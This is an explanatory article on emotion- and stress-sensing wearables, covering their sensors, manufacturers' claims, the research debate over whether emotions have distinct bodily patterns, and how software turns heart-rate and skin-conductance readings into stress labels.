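# Emotion recognition and mood regulation by wearable devices: accuracy, decoding claims and ethics

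## What emotion-sensing wearables measure and what they claim

Emotion-sensing wearables are watches, rings, wristbands and headbands that record signals from the body or brain and use them to estimate how the wearer feels. Most show a stress level, and some name an emotion. Related products try to improve the wearer's mood with vibration or other stimulation. The sensors are mostly the same ones that track heart rate during a workout, and they are taking readings more often. The newest Apple Watch measures heart rate every five seconds, as Kollat (2026) reported in *Apple Watch Series 12 checks your heart rate 60 times more often*. Software has to infer feelings from such signals because wrist sensors can't measure them directly, and how far to trust the inference depends partly on how "feeling" is defined.

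### Feelings, emotions and moods

A feeling is an episode of conscious experience, such as feeling angry at this moment. An emotion is a reaction, usually to something in particular, that includes dispositions to feel, think, attend and act in certain ways. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, points out that a person can be angry without feeling angry at that moment. A tenant may be angry with a landlord for a month but feel angry for perhaps an hour of that time. A mood, such as boredom or elation, is longer and more diffuse, and affects a person's reactions in general.

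A wearable's reading at 3.15 in the afternoon can at best capture what the body is doing at that moment. A tenant who is angry with a landlord may be laughing with friends at the time, and the sensor would probably find no sign of the anger. A mood could show only as a tendency across many readings.

Scholars in other fields distinguish affect, feeling and emotion differently. *Emotional Biosensing* (Howell, Chuang and colleagues, 2018) describes a view from media studies on which "affect" is a change in the body that comes before awareness. It becomes a feeling when the person notices it, and an emotion when the person gives it a culturally familiar name.

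Psychologists often place feelings on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated the person is, from calm to excited. Excitement and distress are both high in arousal, but only excitement is pleasant. Relaxation (pleasant) and sluggishness (unpleasant) are both low in arousal. Happiness and sadness differ in valence and are in the middle for arousal.

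One influential model of emotion defines "positive affect" as pleasantness combined with high arousal, so feeling excited counts as positive affect and feeling happy does not. In *There is no happiness in positive affect*, LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024) reviewed a random sample of 140 research articles and found that over half of those using this model misinterpreted it. A study that links a body signal to "positive affect" may therefore have found a sign of excitement, not of pleasure as such.

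### One racing heart, three people

Suppose three people each have a pulse of 130. The first is running up a hill. The runner's heart is beating fast because the muscles need blood, and the runner may feel marvellous, dreadful or nothing much. The second is lying in bed and has just heard a window break downstairs, and the third has just opened a letter with wonderful news. Both are highly aroused, but the state is unpleasant for the second and very pleasant for the third.

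Physiological stress is bodily activation, whatever caused it, while felt stress is what a person would report. A frightened person has both, but people can be physiologically stressed without feeling stressed. Much confusion about stress-tracking watches comes from using "stress" for both.

A fast pulse can accompany delight as well as distress, as data from football fans suggest. Adam, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring football fever through wearable technology*, collected Garmin watch data from 229 fans of Arminia Bielefeld, a third-division German club that reached the 2025 cup final. The fans' average heart rate was lowest shortly after the opponents' fourth goal, presumably when they were most miserable, so anyone who took a fast pulse for distress would have concluded that they were at their most relaxed. When Arminia, losing 4–0, scored twice in the last minutes, the average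 rose by around 10 beats per minute, to about its level in the tense opening quarter of an hour, although the team still had almost no chance according to the betting odds.

Several things complicate the example. Nobody asked the fans minute by minute how they felt, some of them must have jumped up and down, and among the 37 who answered a questionnaire, those who drank had pulses 11.7% higher than the others after Arminia's first goal. The same complications affect a watch's readings in ordinary life. In a small laboratory study, *Autonomic Nervous System Activity in Young Subjects Exposed to Orthostatic Posture* (2026), standing up raised the participants' heart rate, but looking at emotional pictures did not.

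### From nerves to sensors

A scare affects the skin of the wrist through the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that regulate the heart, sweat glands, breathing and digestion largely without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for threat or challenge: the heart speeds up, the sweat glands become active and the small vessels in the skin narrow. Its parasympathetic branch promotes rest and slows the heart. According to *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* (2025), either branch can act without the other. The heart can speed up because sympathetic activity rises or because parasympathetic activity falls, and heart rate alone does not distinguish the two.

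In photoplethysmography (PPG), small lights on the back of a watch shine into the skin, and a sensor measures how much light returns. Each heartbeat pushes more blood through the vessels, and blood absorbs light, so the returning light dims with each pulse. The watch counts these dips to get heart rate and times the gaps between them to get heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between successive beats. At 60 beats per minute, for example, the gaps might be 0.95, 1.04 and 0.98 seconds. One common measure of HRV is the square root of the average squared difference between successive gaps. According to the review *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults*, measures of this kind correlate with parasympathetic activity, so a low value often accompanies effort or strain.

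Electrodermal activity (EDA) is a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Sweat is salty, so conductance rises when the sweat glands become active, often long before anyone could see or feel sweat. The sympathetic branch drives these glands, so EDA is the most direct measure of that branch that a wristband can get. It measures only arousal. *Effectiveness of the level of personal relevance of visual autobiographical stimuli*, the protocol of a trial on inducing positive emotions, recommends EDA because it registers emotional arousal whatever the valence.

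A temperature sensor measures the skin under the device. Skin cools when blood vessels narrow and less warm blood reaches the surface, but it also cools in a cold room. An accelerometer detects changes in speed and direction, which software uses mainly to interpret the other signals. In a 2016 article about a wristband from the company Empatica, MIT News explained that a rise in EDA without any change in motion can be a sign of stress, while a sharp rise in both could mean a dangerous seizure in a person with epilepsy.

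Unlike all of these, electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They pick up voltages of a few millionths of a volt, which arise when very many nerve cells near the surface of the brain act together. The signal does not pass through the autonomic nerves, but blinking and clenching the jaw disturb it badly. Because EEG needs contact with the head, it is used in headbands and headsets rather than watches.

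Evidence is mixed on how strongly pleasant emotions show up in autonomic signals. The attachment review cites a meta-analysis by Behnke and colleagues in which positive emotions produced weak and highly variable bodily changes, or none. It infers that autonomic measurements can detect only negative valence, which seems to overstate what the sensors can do. *Heart Rate Variability's Association with Positive and Negative Affect in Daily Life*, a week-long study of people wearing heart monitors, found that both enthusiasm and physical activity were associated with signs of sympathetic activation. If a signal rises with fear, sometimes with enthusiasm and reliably with climbing stairs, a rise in it does not establish that anything is wrong.

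### Affective computing

The research field behind these products is affective computing. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Laboratory, defined it in a 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, as computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotion, and most accounts date the field from her 1997 book of the same name. Picard had been trying to build computers that could see and hear, and came to think that emotion shapes what people perceive and choose. In *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE* (2010), she recalled reading about the inventor Manfred Clynes, whose "sentograph" recorded how people pressed a fixed button while feeling joy, anger or reverence. Picard said in Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014) that emotion was not something "anybody serious wanted to be associated with". Early systems worked mostly from faces and voices, and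 wearables came later. Most studies in KeAi's *Systematic review of multimodal physiological signals from wearable sensors for affective computing* (2025) have tens of participants and treat people's own ratings as the right answer. *Emotion Recognition from Peripheral Physiological Signals* (2026) covers 386 papers on skin response, heart rate and breathing, and notes that few of the algorithms use any theory of emotion.

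### Four claims in one sales page

Marketing for these devices conflates four claims: that the device measures a body signal, infers a state such as stress, names an emotion, and changes how the wearer feels. Huawei makes all four claims about its watches. Each claim needs different evidence, and evidence for one does little to support the next.

**Measuring a signal.** Google's *How Fitbit can help you measure stress* says the Pixel Watch's sensor detects "tiny changes in your skin's sweat level". For this to be true, the readings must agree with those of a good laboratory instrument on the same person at the same time, even when the strap is loose or the arm moves. Engineers can check that without asking anybody how they feel. This is the easiest of the four claims to establish, but nothing about emotion follows from it. In the same sentence, Google also says that these changes can point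 to possible signs of stress.

A Garmin watch infers stress from heart rate variability recorded while the wearer is inactive. Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* says this analysis is used "to determine your overall stress", which the watch scores from 0 to 100, with anything above 75 counted as high. If Garmin means physiological stress, the score has to follow autonomic activation, and the rise among fans in the football study, from an average of about 31 on ordinary days to about 44 on the day of the final, does not count against the claim. If Garmin means felt stress, the score has to match whether people say they are stressed. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) casts doubt on that second claim, because it found that Garmin's score had only marginal value for predicting what people reported.

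*How we trained Fitbit's Body Response feature to detect stress* describes how Google developed the stress detector in its Fitbit Sense 2 watch. Google put volunteers through a mock job interview and a surprise maths test in front of three judges, then had people wear prototypes for a week and log their stress. It reports that the algorithm could identify the stressful periods, but not how often it raised an alarm when nobody was stressed. Without that number, the result means rather little. Google also concedes that a first date or a big party produces many of the same signals. The watch switches the detector off during exercise to avoid mistaking exertion for stress, but because the detector only picks up arousal, the watch has to ask wearers whether they are frightened or delighted.

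**Naming an emotion.** On its page for the Watch GT 6, Huawei says the watch "categorises your emotions into 12 types of subtle states", which it displays as flowers under the headings pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. For this to work, each state would have to produce a distinguishable pattern in signals that can be measured at the wrist. The patterns would also have to stay recognisable across people and situations, or the watch would at least have to learn each wearer's own. The dispute over whether even amusement, anger and fear have distinct bodily patterns goes back to William James, as *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate* recounts. Even sorting emotions into pleasant and unpleasant is hard, because that distinction concerns valence, and signals from the wrist mostly follow arousal.

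Huawei's support pages are much more modest than its sales page. In *Accuracy of watch-based emotion tracking*, a help text for the earlier GT 5 series, Huawei writes, "Only you can know how you're really feeling", and lists caffeine, alcohol, medication and the fit of the strap among the factors that can distort the reading. It adds that wearers can edit a record they think is wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the promise of twelve subtle states, but it claims far less than the older marketing quoted by Howell and colleagues, in which Microsoft promised of its Band, a wristband it no longer sells, "This device can know me better than I know myself".

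**Changing how the wearer feels.** Apollo Neuro sells a band, at a list price of $448, whose vibrations it says "influence the way you feel". The company says the band does not track biometrics, so this claim can be true or false regardless of the others. Apollo Neuro's comparison table credits its own band and two rival products with improving mood, but not Whoop, a band that tracks biometrics.

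For the claim to hold, wearers have to feel better than they would have felt without the vibrations. Before-and-after reports are not enough to establish this, because people tend to buy such a device when they feel bad, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. They may also feel calmer because they are wearing something that is supposed to calm them. A study therefore needs a sham control group, whose device seems to work but delivers no active treatment, and it has to measure how wearers say they feel. Apollo Neuro also advertises an 11% increase in heart rate variability, but that increase could be real in someone who feels no better.

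## Whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern

A watch that names its wearer's emotion depends on an inference from the body to the mind. Written out for fear, it runs:

1. Whenever people are afraid, their bodies show the same pattern.
2. No other state produces that pattern.
3. So a person whose body shows the pattern is afraid.

Psychologists call the first premise consistency and the second specificity. The conclusion needs only specificity, because if only fear produces the pattern, then the pattern shows fear. But without consistency, a detector misses any fear that occurs without the pattern, and one that misses most fear is of little use, even if its detections are always correct.

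"Fear raises heart rate" supports consistency at most. Nearly everyone with measles has a fever, but a fever does not show that someone has measles, because flu and tonsillitis cause fevers too. To get from "fear raises heart rate" to "a raised heart rate shows fear", one would have to add that little else raises it, and stairs, coffee and good news all do. (How often those other causes occur also matters, as the accuracy figures will show.)

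A better sign of measles is the small white spots that appear inside the cheeks. Some patients never get them, but practically no other illness produces them. Several signs can also be distinctive together even if none is distinctive alone, and emotion recognition relies on this possibility. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (Hoemann, Khan and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example for fear, in which the heart speeds up, the sweat glands become more active and the skin cools.

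### Two theories of what an emotion is

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) divides theories of emotion into two groups and derives different predictions about bodily patterns from each.

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Robert Levenson defend the classical view that each basic emotion is a distinct reaction with its own autonomic "fingerprint". Most lists of basic emotions include anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness. On this view, an angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh, but the same central state of anger underlies all of these and produces the same bodily pattern. According to *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, the psychologist Gerhard Stemmler expects distinct patterns because emotions have different goals, and the body has to prepare differently for each. Classical theorists allow for some variation, which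 they attribute to factors outside the emotion itself, such as measurement error or people's efforts to control themselves.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and Karen Quigley, psychologists at Northeastern University, defend the constructionist view. They hold that the body prepares for whatever the situation demands. Someone who shouts and waves their arms in anger needs more energy than someone who broods silently after a reprimand from a supervisor, so their bodies should respond differently. Both episodes count as anger because people group them under one concept. Barrett and Quigley compare an emotion to a biological species, which since Darwin has meant a population of varied individuals. The average of such a population need not describe any of its members, just as no American family had the 2014 average of 3.13 people.

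If the classical view is right, studies of the same emotion should find similar bodily changes, and the changes in anger should differ from those in fear. Constructionists expect studies of the same emotion to disagree widely and the changes in different emotions to overlap. They also expect differences in laboratory method to explain little of the disagreement. Their view is harder to refute because it fits the evidence whether or not an emotion shows a bodily change on average.

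### What 202 laboratory studies found

Siegel and colleagues pooled experiments published in English between 1950 and 2013. In each, researchers tried to induce a particular emotion in healthy adults, with methods such as films, imagined scenes or harassment, and recorded how an autonomic measure changed from its resting level. The paper reports 202 studies in its abstract and 204 in its methods section, with 8,443 participants. Of the 739 results, 286 come from anger studies, partly because many experiments provoke people while measuring their blood pressure.

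A single experiment often yields several results from the same people, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and an analysis that treated these as independent would count those people several times over. The team therefore used a multilevel model, which treats result *j* in study *k* as a sum:

result = overall average + *V*ₖ + *U*ⱼₖ + *e*ⱼₖ

Here *V*ₖ is how far the whole study departs from the average, *U*ⱼₖ is how far this result departs from the rest of its study, and *e*ⱼₖ is sampling error, which comes from chance differences in who took part. The team fitted the model separately for five emotions and for neutral material, such as a dull film.

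There was enough data for 35 combinations of emotion and measure. The average rose in 59.4% of the autonomic variables according to the abstract, and in 22 of the 35 combinations (63%) according to the results section, a difference too small to matter. In 54% of cases according to the abstract, and 16 of the 35 (46%) according to the results section, at least 30% of the variation between results was heterogeneity, meaning disagreement beyond what sampling error would produce.

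The problem appears in the two measures closest to what a wristband records. Average changes are given in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Condition | Heart rate: average change | Heart rate: heterogeneity | Skin conductance responses: average change | Skin conductance responses: heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 65% | 0.45 | 16% |
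| Fear | 0.49 | 83% | 0.61 | 49% |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 34% | 0.50 | none found |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 46% | 0.45 | none found |
| Disgust | 0.07 | none found | 0.48 | none found |
| Neutral | 0.21 | none found | 0.15 | 13% |

Skin conductance responses, which are brief rises in electrodermal activity, increased by about the same amount in all five emotions, so they are almost no help in identifying which emotion a person has. The studies agreed with one another for happiness, sadness and disgust, although the figure for sadness rests on only four results.

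Heart rate rose by about half a standard deviation in both anger and fear, so it doesn't separate the two. It hardly changed in disgust, but little change would also be expected in somebody who feels nothing in particular. The results for fear varied so much that heart rate fell in a few studies. The largest average change overall was in breathing rate during anger, at 1.47 standard deviations, but it came from five results that varied widely, and breathing also sped up in fear.

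Siegel and colleagues tested whether differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. They looked at how the experimenters induced the emotion, how rigorous they were, whether they asked participants what they had felt, and who the participants were. Some of these factors made a difference in some cases. For example, studies that included only women found larger rises in blood pressure during anger. But no group of factors explained more than 5% of the variation for any emotion tested, and there were too few results on disgust to test it.

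Journals prefer striking results, so averages taken from published work tend to be too high. When the team modelled severe publication bias, the average change across all measures fell from 0.51 to 0.35 for anger and from 0.30 to 0.14 for sadness, and heterogeneity grew for anger, sadness and happiness. Another correction, which estimates how many studies are missing and adds estimated results for them, lowered the average for fear from 0.40 to 0.14 but raised it for anger from 0.48 to 0.62. The abstract mentions only reductions. Publication bias probably inflated some of these averages, but how much is uncertain.

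### Looking for patterns across several measures

Each emotion could still have a distinctive combination of signals. To look for one, Siegel and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns boundaries between categories, to sort 241 cases into the five emotions and neutral. Each case was one experiment's average results for one condition. They trained the algorithm on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times so that each case was tested once.

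The algorithm got 76 of the 241 cases right, or 31.5%. The paper gives no figure for chance. Picking at random among the six categories would be right 16.7% of the time, but always answering "anger" would have scored 31.1%, because 75 of the cases were anger. The algorithm leaned towards that answer. It recognised 46 of the 75 anger cases but only 4 of the 37 fear cases, and it labelled 11 of the fear cases as anger. If each category counts equally, its average hit rate was about 25%, against 16.7% for random guessing, so the measures may contain a little information about which emotion the experimenters were trying to induce.

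This test was rough because most experiments had recorded only a few of the measures, and an algorithm had to fill in more than half of the values. The cases were also averages over groups, whereas a watch works with one person's data. A model with complete recordings from individuals might do better, and several laboratories have reported success with such models. However, Siegel and colleagues point to two experiments, from 2010 and 2013, that used the same films and music. Each found patterns that distinguished the emotions, but the two sets of patterns did not match.

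Siegel and colleagues add that even a successful classifier would not prove the classical view right, since the pattern it learns could be a statistical summary that no actual episode of anger matches, just as no family has the average 3.13 members. This matters to theorists, but a person who buys a watch has no reason to care as long as the label is right. The failure to replicate is much more serious for the buyer, because a pattern that doesn't carry over from one laboratory to another probably won't carry over to the buyer's home.

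The meta-analysis is strong evidence against a simple bodily fingerprint for each emotion in the measures researchers usually take, but weaker evidence for constructionism. Barrett and Quigley, the senior authors, hold that the variation follows the demands of the situation. They acknowledge that few of the experiments recorded those demands, so the meta-analysis could not test this directly, and some of the variation could be noise.

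### Replies from the classical side

A 2010 review by the psychologist Sylvia Kreibig covered 134 studies of 16 emotions and concluded that autonomic patterns distinguish them. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig reported the most typical response to each emotion without defining "typical" numerically or giving larger studies more weight. A typical response can also seem consistent when the studies behind it disagree. The objection seems right, and it means the review cannot establish that each emotion has its own bodily pattern, although such patterns may still exist.

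Kreibig also suggested that some emotions have subforms, with the heart speeding up in disgust at contamination and slowing down in disgust at mutilation. The average change in heart rate across both would be close to zero, which is what Siegel and colleagues found for disgust. But if some experiments had induced one kind of disgust and some the other, their heart-rate results should have differed widely, and the 12 results varied no more than expected from sampling error. The proposal could still be true if many experiments mixed the two kinds. It would also make emotion recognition harder, because a device would have to learn a separate pattern for each subform.

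Researchers also disagreed about what earlier meta-analyses showed. Barrett's *Peripheral physiological changes during emotion* lists four, including the one with Siegel, and acknowledges that the researchers behind two of them believed they had found support for fingerprints. One, from 2004, compared anger with fear in 15 studies. It found average differences in breathing rate, facial temperature and diastolic blood pressure, among other measures, but not in heart rate, which watches measure most readily. Barrett replies that its author ignored the large variation around those averages.

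Levenson argues that laboratory emotions, such as those aroused by a photograph of a snake, are too weak to show distinct bodily patterns, which might appear only when the emotion is strong. *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate* repeats a related complaint, that many early experimenters never made sure they had aroused the emotion at all. In the meta-analysis, how rigorously experimenters induced the emotion made no reliable difference for the four emotions with enough data to check. But few of the experiments recorded how intensely people felt the emotion, and nobody has an objective test of whether an emotion has occurred, so Levenson could still be right about terror and rage. Even then, the patterns would be of little use to a company whose watch names emotions all day, because most everyday emotions are mild.

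### Patterns that last a few seconds

Most of the pooled studies averaged a signal over a whole film or task, which could hide an emotion's pattern if the emotion comes in bursts. Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues therefore analysed recordings second by second in *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022). They showed 45 healthy older adults (average age 73.6) five clips of about 90 seconds each, chosen to evoke awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. Sensors on the chest and fingers provided eight measures of heart activity, breathing, sweat and skin temperature.

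The team reduced the eight measures to five underlying components, averaged these across participants, and used an algorithm to group the seconds by similarity, with no information about which clip they came from. The algorithm found five bodily states, which matched the clips well. One state covered every second of the awe clip, and another covered 92% of the sad one. The weakest match was for disgust, at 67%. This is the best recent evidence for the classical side, and it suggests that averaging over whole tasks hides some structure.

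The match was much looser for individuals. On average, a participant spent 45% of the amusement clip in the state that went with amusement, 28% of the disgust clip in the disgust state, and 24% of the love clip in the love state. With five states, an even spread would give 20%. The states typically lasted between 2.5 and 6 seconds, so people moved in and out of them throughout a clip. A watch has only one person's recording and cannot average it with those of 44 other people watching the same moment of the same scene.

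It is also unclear whether the states are specific to the emotions. Participants saw one clip per emotion, always in the same order, so a state that appeared during the amusing clip could be tied to amusement or to that particular video of a baby laughing at torn paper. The team ruled out brightness, contrast and sound as explanations. But the time participants spent in a state was unrelated to how strongly they said they had felt the emotion, although the three-point rating scale may have been too coarse to show a relationship. Fainter versions of the same states also took up about 28% of a rest period in which participants looked at a black X. This is evidence against specificity unless participants briefly felt emotions such as awe and amusement during the rest period, a possibility Pasquini and colleagues leave open. They think it "improbable that we discovered the singular physiological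 fingerprint" of any emotion.

### Patterns specific to one person

Each person might have their own bodily patterns for emotions, even if no pattern is shared by everybody. Maria's anger might always look the same in her body but quite different from Tom's. Consistency and specificity would then have to hold only within one person, and a watch could learn its wearer's patterns over time. Siegel and colleagues regard this as a real possibility, and suggest that a person might have several recurring patterns for anger.

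Hoemann and colleagues, again including Barrett and Quigley, looked for such patterns in daily life. Participants wore chest sensors for eight hours a day on about 14 days. When a participant had not been moving but the time between their heartbeats changed sharply, a phone prompted them to report how pleasant and how activated they felt and to describe the feeling in their own words. For each of the 46 people in the analysis, an algorithm grouped these moments by changes in six measures of heart function.

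The study found between three and eight recurring bodily patterns per person, 219 in all, and they did not match the emotion words people used. On average, a person used the same emotion word for moments in two different patterns. One participant had four patterns and used "tired", "calm", "uncomfortable" and "bored" for a substantial number of moments in each. Some patterns recurred across people, but even the most common one went with words as different as "happy", "calm", "annoyed" and "bored".

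This is a serious problem for the idea of personal fingerprints, but it doesn't refute it. All six measures concerned the heart, so the study would have missed a pattern in the skin. Many of the participants were students sitting in class or at a desk, and may rarely have been very angry or frightened. The algorithm also looked for the most prominent patterns in each person's heart activity, which may reflect posture and breathing more than anything else. Posture did differ between patterns more than feelings did. An algorithm trained on a person's own emotion words might find a fainter pattern that matches those words.

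There is some evidence that training a model on one person's data helps, though *A Comparison of Personalized and Generalized Approaches to Emotion Recognition* notes that the vast majority of research builds general models. In *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors*, personal models recognised stress significantly better than models trained on a group, but their accuracy was still low compared with that in many other studies. Detecting stress is also much easier than telling anger from fear. To identify a person's anger, a personal model would have to learn every bodily pattern that accompanies it, and none of those patterns could also occur when the person is frightened or running for a bus.

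### Pleasantness, arousal and stress

Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis tested whether autonomic measures distinguish named emotions. They say in a footnote that they will separately address whether the measures show how pleasant or how activated a person feels. The meta-analysis therefore does not test the claims of a watch that is said only to detect arousal.

Some of its results are encouraging for measuring arousal. Skin conductance responses rose at least about three times as much in every emotion as they did with neutral material, as one would expect if sweating followed arousal whatever its cause. Pasquini and colleagues likewise found one component, mainly faster and shallower breathing, that rose during all five clips and fell between them.

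The evidence on valence conflicts. Barrett says that the measures in a 2000 meta-analysis distinguished, at best, pleasant from unpleasant feelings. *Reliability of Physiological Responses Induced by Basic Emotions* likewise reports that Kreibig's review found more consistent patterns for valence than for particular emotions, because negative emotions produced stronger responses. But higher arousal would also produce stronger responses, so the difference may not reflect unpleasantness itself.

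In the daily-life study by Hoemann and colleagues, ratings of pleasantness differed between a person's bodily patterns in only two of the 46 participants, and ratings of arousal in only four, which is about what chance would produce. But the study prompted participants by phone only when their heart had just sped up or slowed down, so it could not compare those moments with steadier parts of the day.

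The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about stress. Siegel and colleagues excluded experiments that their authors described only as inducing stress, unless other researchers consistently used the same task to induce one particular emotion, such as anger.

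## How body signals become an emotion label

To turn a wearable's readings into a label such as "stressed", software cleans the signals, cuts them into short windows, summarises each window in a few numbers, adjusts these for the wearer, and passes them to a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples. *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) presents recordings from 15 people that many researchers have since used to build stress detectors. In one part of the experiment, each participant gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel for about ten minutes while a wristband recorded pulse, movement, skin conductance and skin temperature. This produced about 100,000 numbers per person, all labelled "stress".

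### Cleaning the signal and cutting it into windows

Cleaning removes changes that are too slow or too fast to come from the body. For the optical pulse signal, *Enhancing Generalization in PPG-Based Emotion Measurement with a CNN-TCN-LSTM Model* (Alghoul, Al Osman and El Saddik, 2025) used a filter that keeps only rhythms between 0.7 and 3.7 cycles per second, or about 40 to 220 heartbeats a minute. Such a filter removes slow drift, but not the effect of an arm swinging once a second, which has the same rhythm as a pulse of 60 beats a minute. Software can use the accelerometer to find and discard stretches with such movement, but this leaves gaps in the data.

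The software then cuts the signal into windows. Schmidt and colleagues used 60-second windows for most of the body signals and started a new one every quarter of a second, so neighbouring windows were almost identical. They got about 133,000 windows from only 540 minutes of data, 36 minutes from each of 15 people.

A longer window contains more heartbeats and gives steadier measurements, but it blurs brief reactions and delays the result. The 22 studies of stress detection from skin conductance alone covered in Liu and Ning's *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (2026) used windows from 3.5 seconds to 5 minutes long. The bodily states that Pasquini and colleagues identified typically lasted 2.5 to 6 seconds, so a one-minute window would average over ten or more of them.

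### Turning heartbeats and sweat into numbers

Next, the software calculates features, which are summary numbers such as the average heart rate in a window. A common one is the measure of heart rate variability mentioned earlier, RMSSD (root mean square of successive differences). For *n* beat intervals, written *I*₁ to *I*ₙ, it is:

RMSSD = √( [(*I*₂ − *I*₁)² + (*I*₃ − *I*₂)² + … + (*I*ₙ − *I*ₙ₋₁)²] / (*n* − 1) )

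Suppose four successive intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds.

1. The differences are +50, −60 and +50.
2. Their squares are 2,500, 3,600 and 2,500, with a mean of about 2,867.
3. The square root of that is about 53.5 milliseconds.

Squaring gives large differences extra weight, so RMSSD is very sensitive to measurement errors. If the sensor misses the beat between the second and third intervals, the software gets 800, 1,640 and 840, and RMSSD jumps to about 820 milliseconds. Even in a minute of similar heartbeats, one missed beat would raise RMSSD from about 54 to about 147 milliseconds. Real effects can be much smaller. In *The sonic energy of background music impacts cognitive performances*, average RMSSD was 40.8 milliseconds in silence and about 36.9 with music. Software therefore has to find and remove implausible intervals before it calculates anything.

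Electrodermal activity has two components that overlap in the recording. The slow, or tonic, component is the general level of skin conductance, which drifts over minutes. The fast, or phasic, component consists of brief rises called skin conductance responses, which Siegel and colleagues included in their meta-analysis. According to Liu and Ning, a typical response takes one to three seconds to rise and two to ten seconds to fall halfway back. A slammed door might cause one response and hardly change the level, while a tense meeting might raise the level for half an hour.

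Software has to estimate the slow and fast components from their sum. The usual program, cvxEDA, models the recording as these two components plus noise. Different programs can give very different estimates. Liu and Ning ran three of them on data they had already rescaled for each recording, and the rescaling had produced negative numbers. One program replaces negative estimates of the slow component with zero, so it returned exactly zero for that component in 60% of the windows. Rescaling the data before separating the components, rather than after, can therefore erase part of the signal. cvxEDA did not have this problem, and it led to the best stress detection on average across five datasets.

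Liu and Ning calculated 116 features from skin conductance alone, including the number of responses and their average height. Neural networks can skip this step and learn directly from the signal, but *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared models across 19 datasets and found that those using features designed by people nearly always did better.

### Adjusting for the person and producing a score

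The same reading can be high for one person and low for another. In *Separating Acute Psychological Stress from Physical Exertion in Biometric Signals*, Bosch (2026) measured 19 people while they sat, walked and cycled, with and without a stressful memory task. During cycling, the task raised the average slow component of EDA from 5.42 to 6.59, but the standard deviation between participants was about 4.

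Researchers often deal with this by converting each reading into a *z*-score:

*z* = (reading − the person's average) / the person's standard deviation

If Maria's resting heart rate averages 62 with a standard deviation of 4, a reading of 70 gives her a *z*-score of 2. For Tom, whose average is 72, the same reading is slightly below normal.

The adjustment depends on an accurate baseline. Bosch measured baseline heart rate while participants sat without a task. A watch has to set its own baseline, and if its wearer is tense throughout the first week, it may treat tension as normal. Liu and Ning instead rescaled each recording using all of its data, including the stressful parts. A watch that gives live readings can't do this because it has only the data recorded so far.

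The classifier then compares the adjusted features with what it learned in training. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether heart rate is well above the person's average. A random forest combines many slightly different trees; Schmidt and colleagues used 100. If 70 of them classify a window as stress, the system can give that window a score of 70. The system's designers choose a cut-off, and the screen shows "stressed" when the score is above it. A lower cut-off catches more stress but causes more false alarms.

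A score of 70 from such a system means that the window resembles the training examples labelled "stress". It does not mean that the wearer is 70% as stressed as a person can be. (Watch makers mostly keep their own formulas secret, so a score on a watch may mean something else again.)

### What disturbs the signals

Some disturbances, such as movement, make a sensor misread the body. Movement also changes the body itself, as some other disturbances do, so even a correct reading can reflect a change that has nothing to do with emotion.

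| Disturbance | Optical pulse signal | Skin conductance | Skin temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | The sensor shifts and software finds false beats; exertion raises heart rate | Electrodes slide and cause sudden jumps; exertion causes sweating | Moving air cools the skin; exertion warms the body |
| Loose fit | Outside light gets in and software misses beats | Contact breaks and the reading drops | The sensor partly measures the air |
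| Heat | Vessels widen and heart rate can rise | Sweating to cool the body can raise the slow component | The skin warms |
| Caffeine | Heart rate and its variability can change | The level can rise | Vessels can narrow and cool the skin |
| Speech | Heart rate rises, and altered breathing changes its variability | Deep breaths can trigger responses | Probably little direct effect |

Exertion is the hardest of these to deal with. In Bosch's experiment, heart rate and RMSSD changed with physical activity, and the stress task had no statistically significant effect on either. The slow component of EDA rose with both activity and stress, averaging 4.44 in people who did the stress task while seated and 4.86 in people who walked without it. A detector that relied on this level alone would have rated the unstressed walkers as more stressed than the seated people doing the task.

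Bosch nevertheless considers slow EDA the most promising of the five measures in the experiment. The effect of the task did not differ reliably between sitting, walking and cycling, so software might estimate the effect of movement from an accelerometer and subtract it. The idea is reasonable, but only 15 participants had usable EDA data. The condition without stress also had no memory task, so the rise in EDA could partly reflect mental effort rather than stress.

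The body's response to stress can also be too weak to distinguish from rest. In *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol*, Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested six people. A model using only wearable signals misclassified psychological stress as rest in half of the time windows, but it recognised hard cycling much more reliably.

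The evidence on heat is less clear. Sweating cools the body, so a hot room should raise skin conductance, but Liu and Ning describe an attempt to remove the influence of temperature from EDA, and the results did not support this idea. Laboratories are rarely very hot, though, so the finding may not apply to a watch worn on a beach.

Studies differ in how strictly they control caffeine. Kaya and colleagues asked participants to avoid it for at least eight hours, while Schmidt and colleagues asked for only one. The body typically needs about five hours to clear half of a dose, so a one-hour rule leaves most of it in the body. People who wear a watch in daily life follow no such rule.

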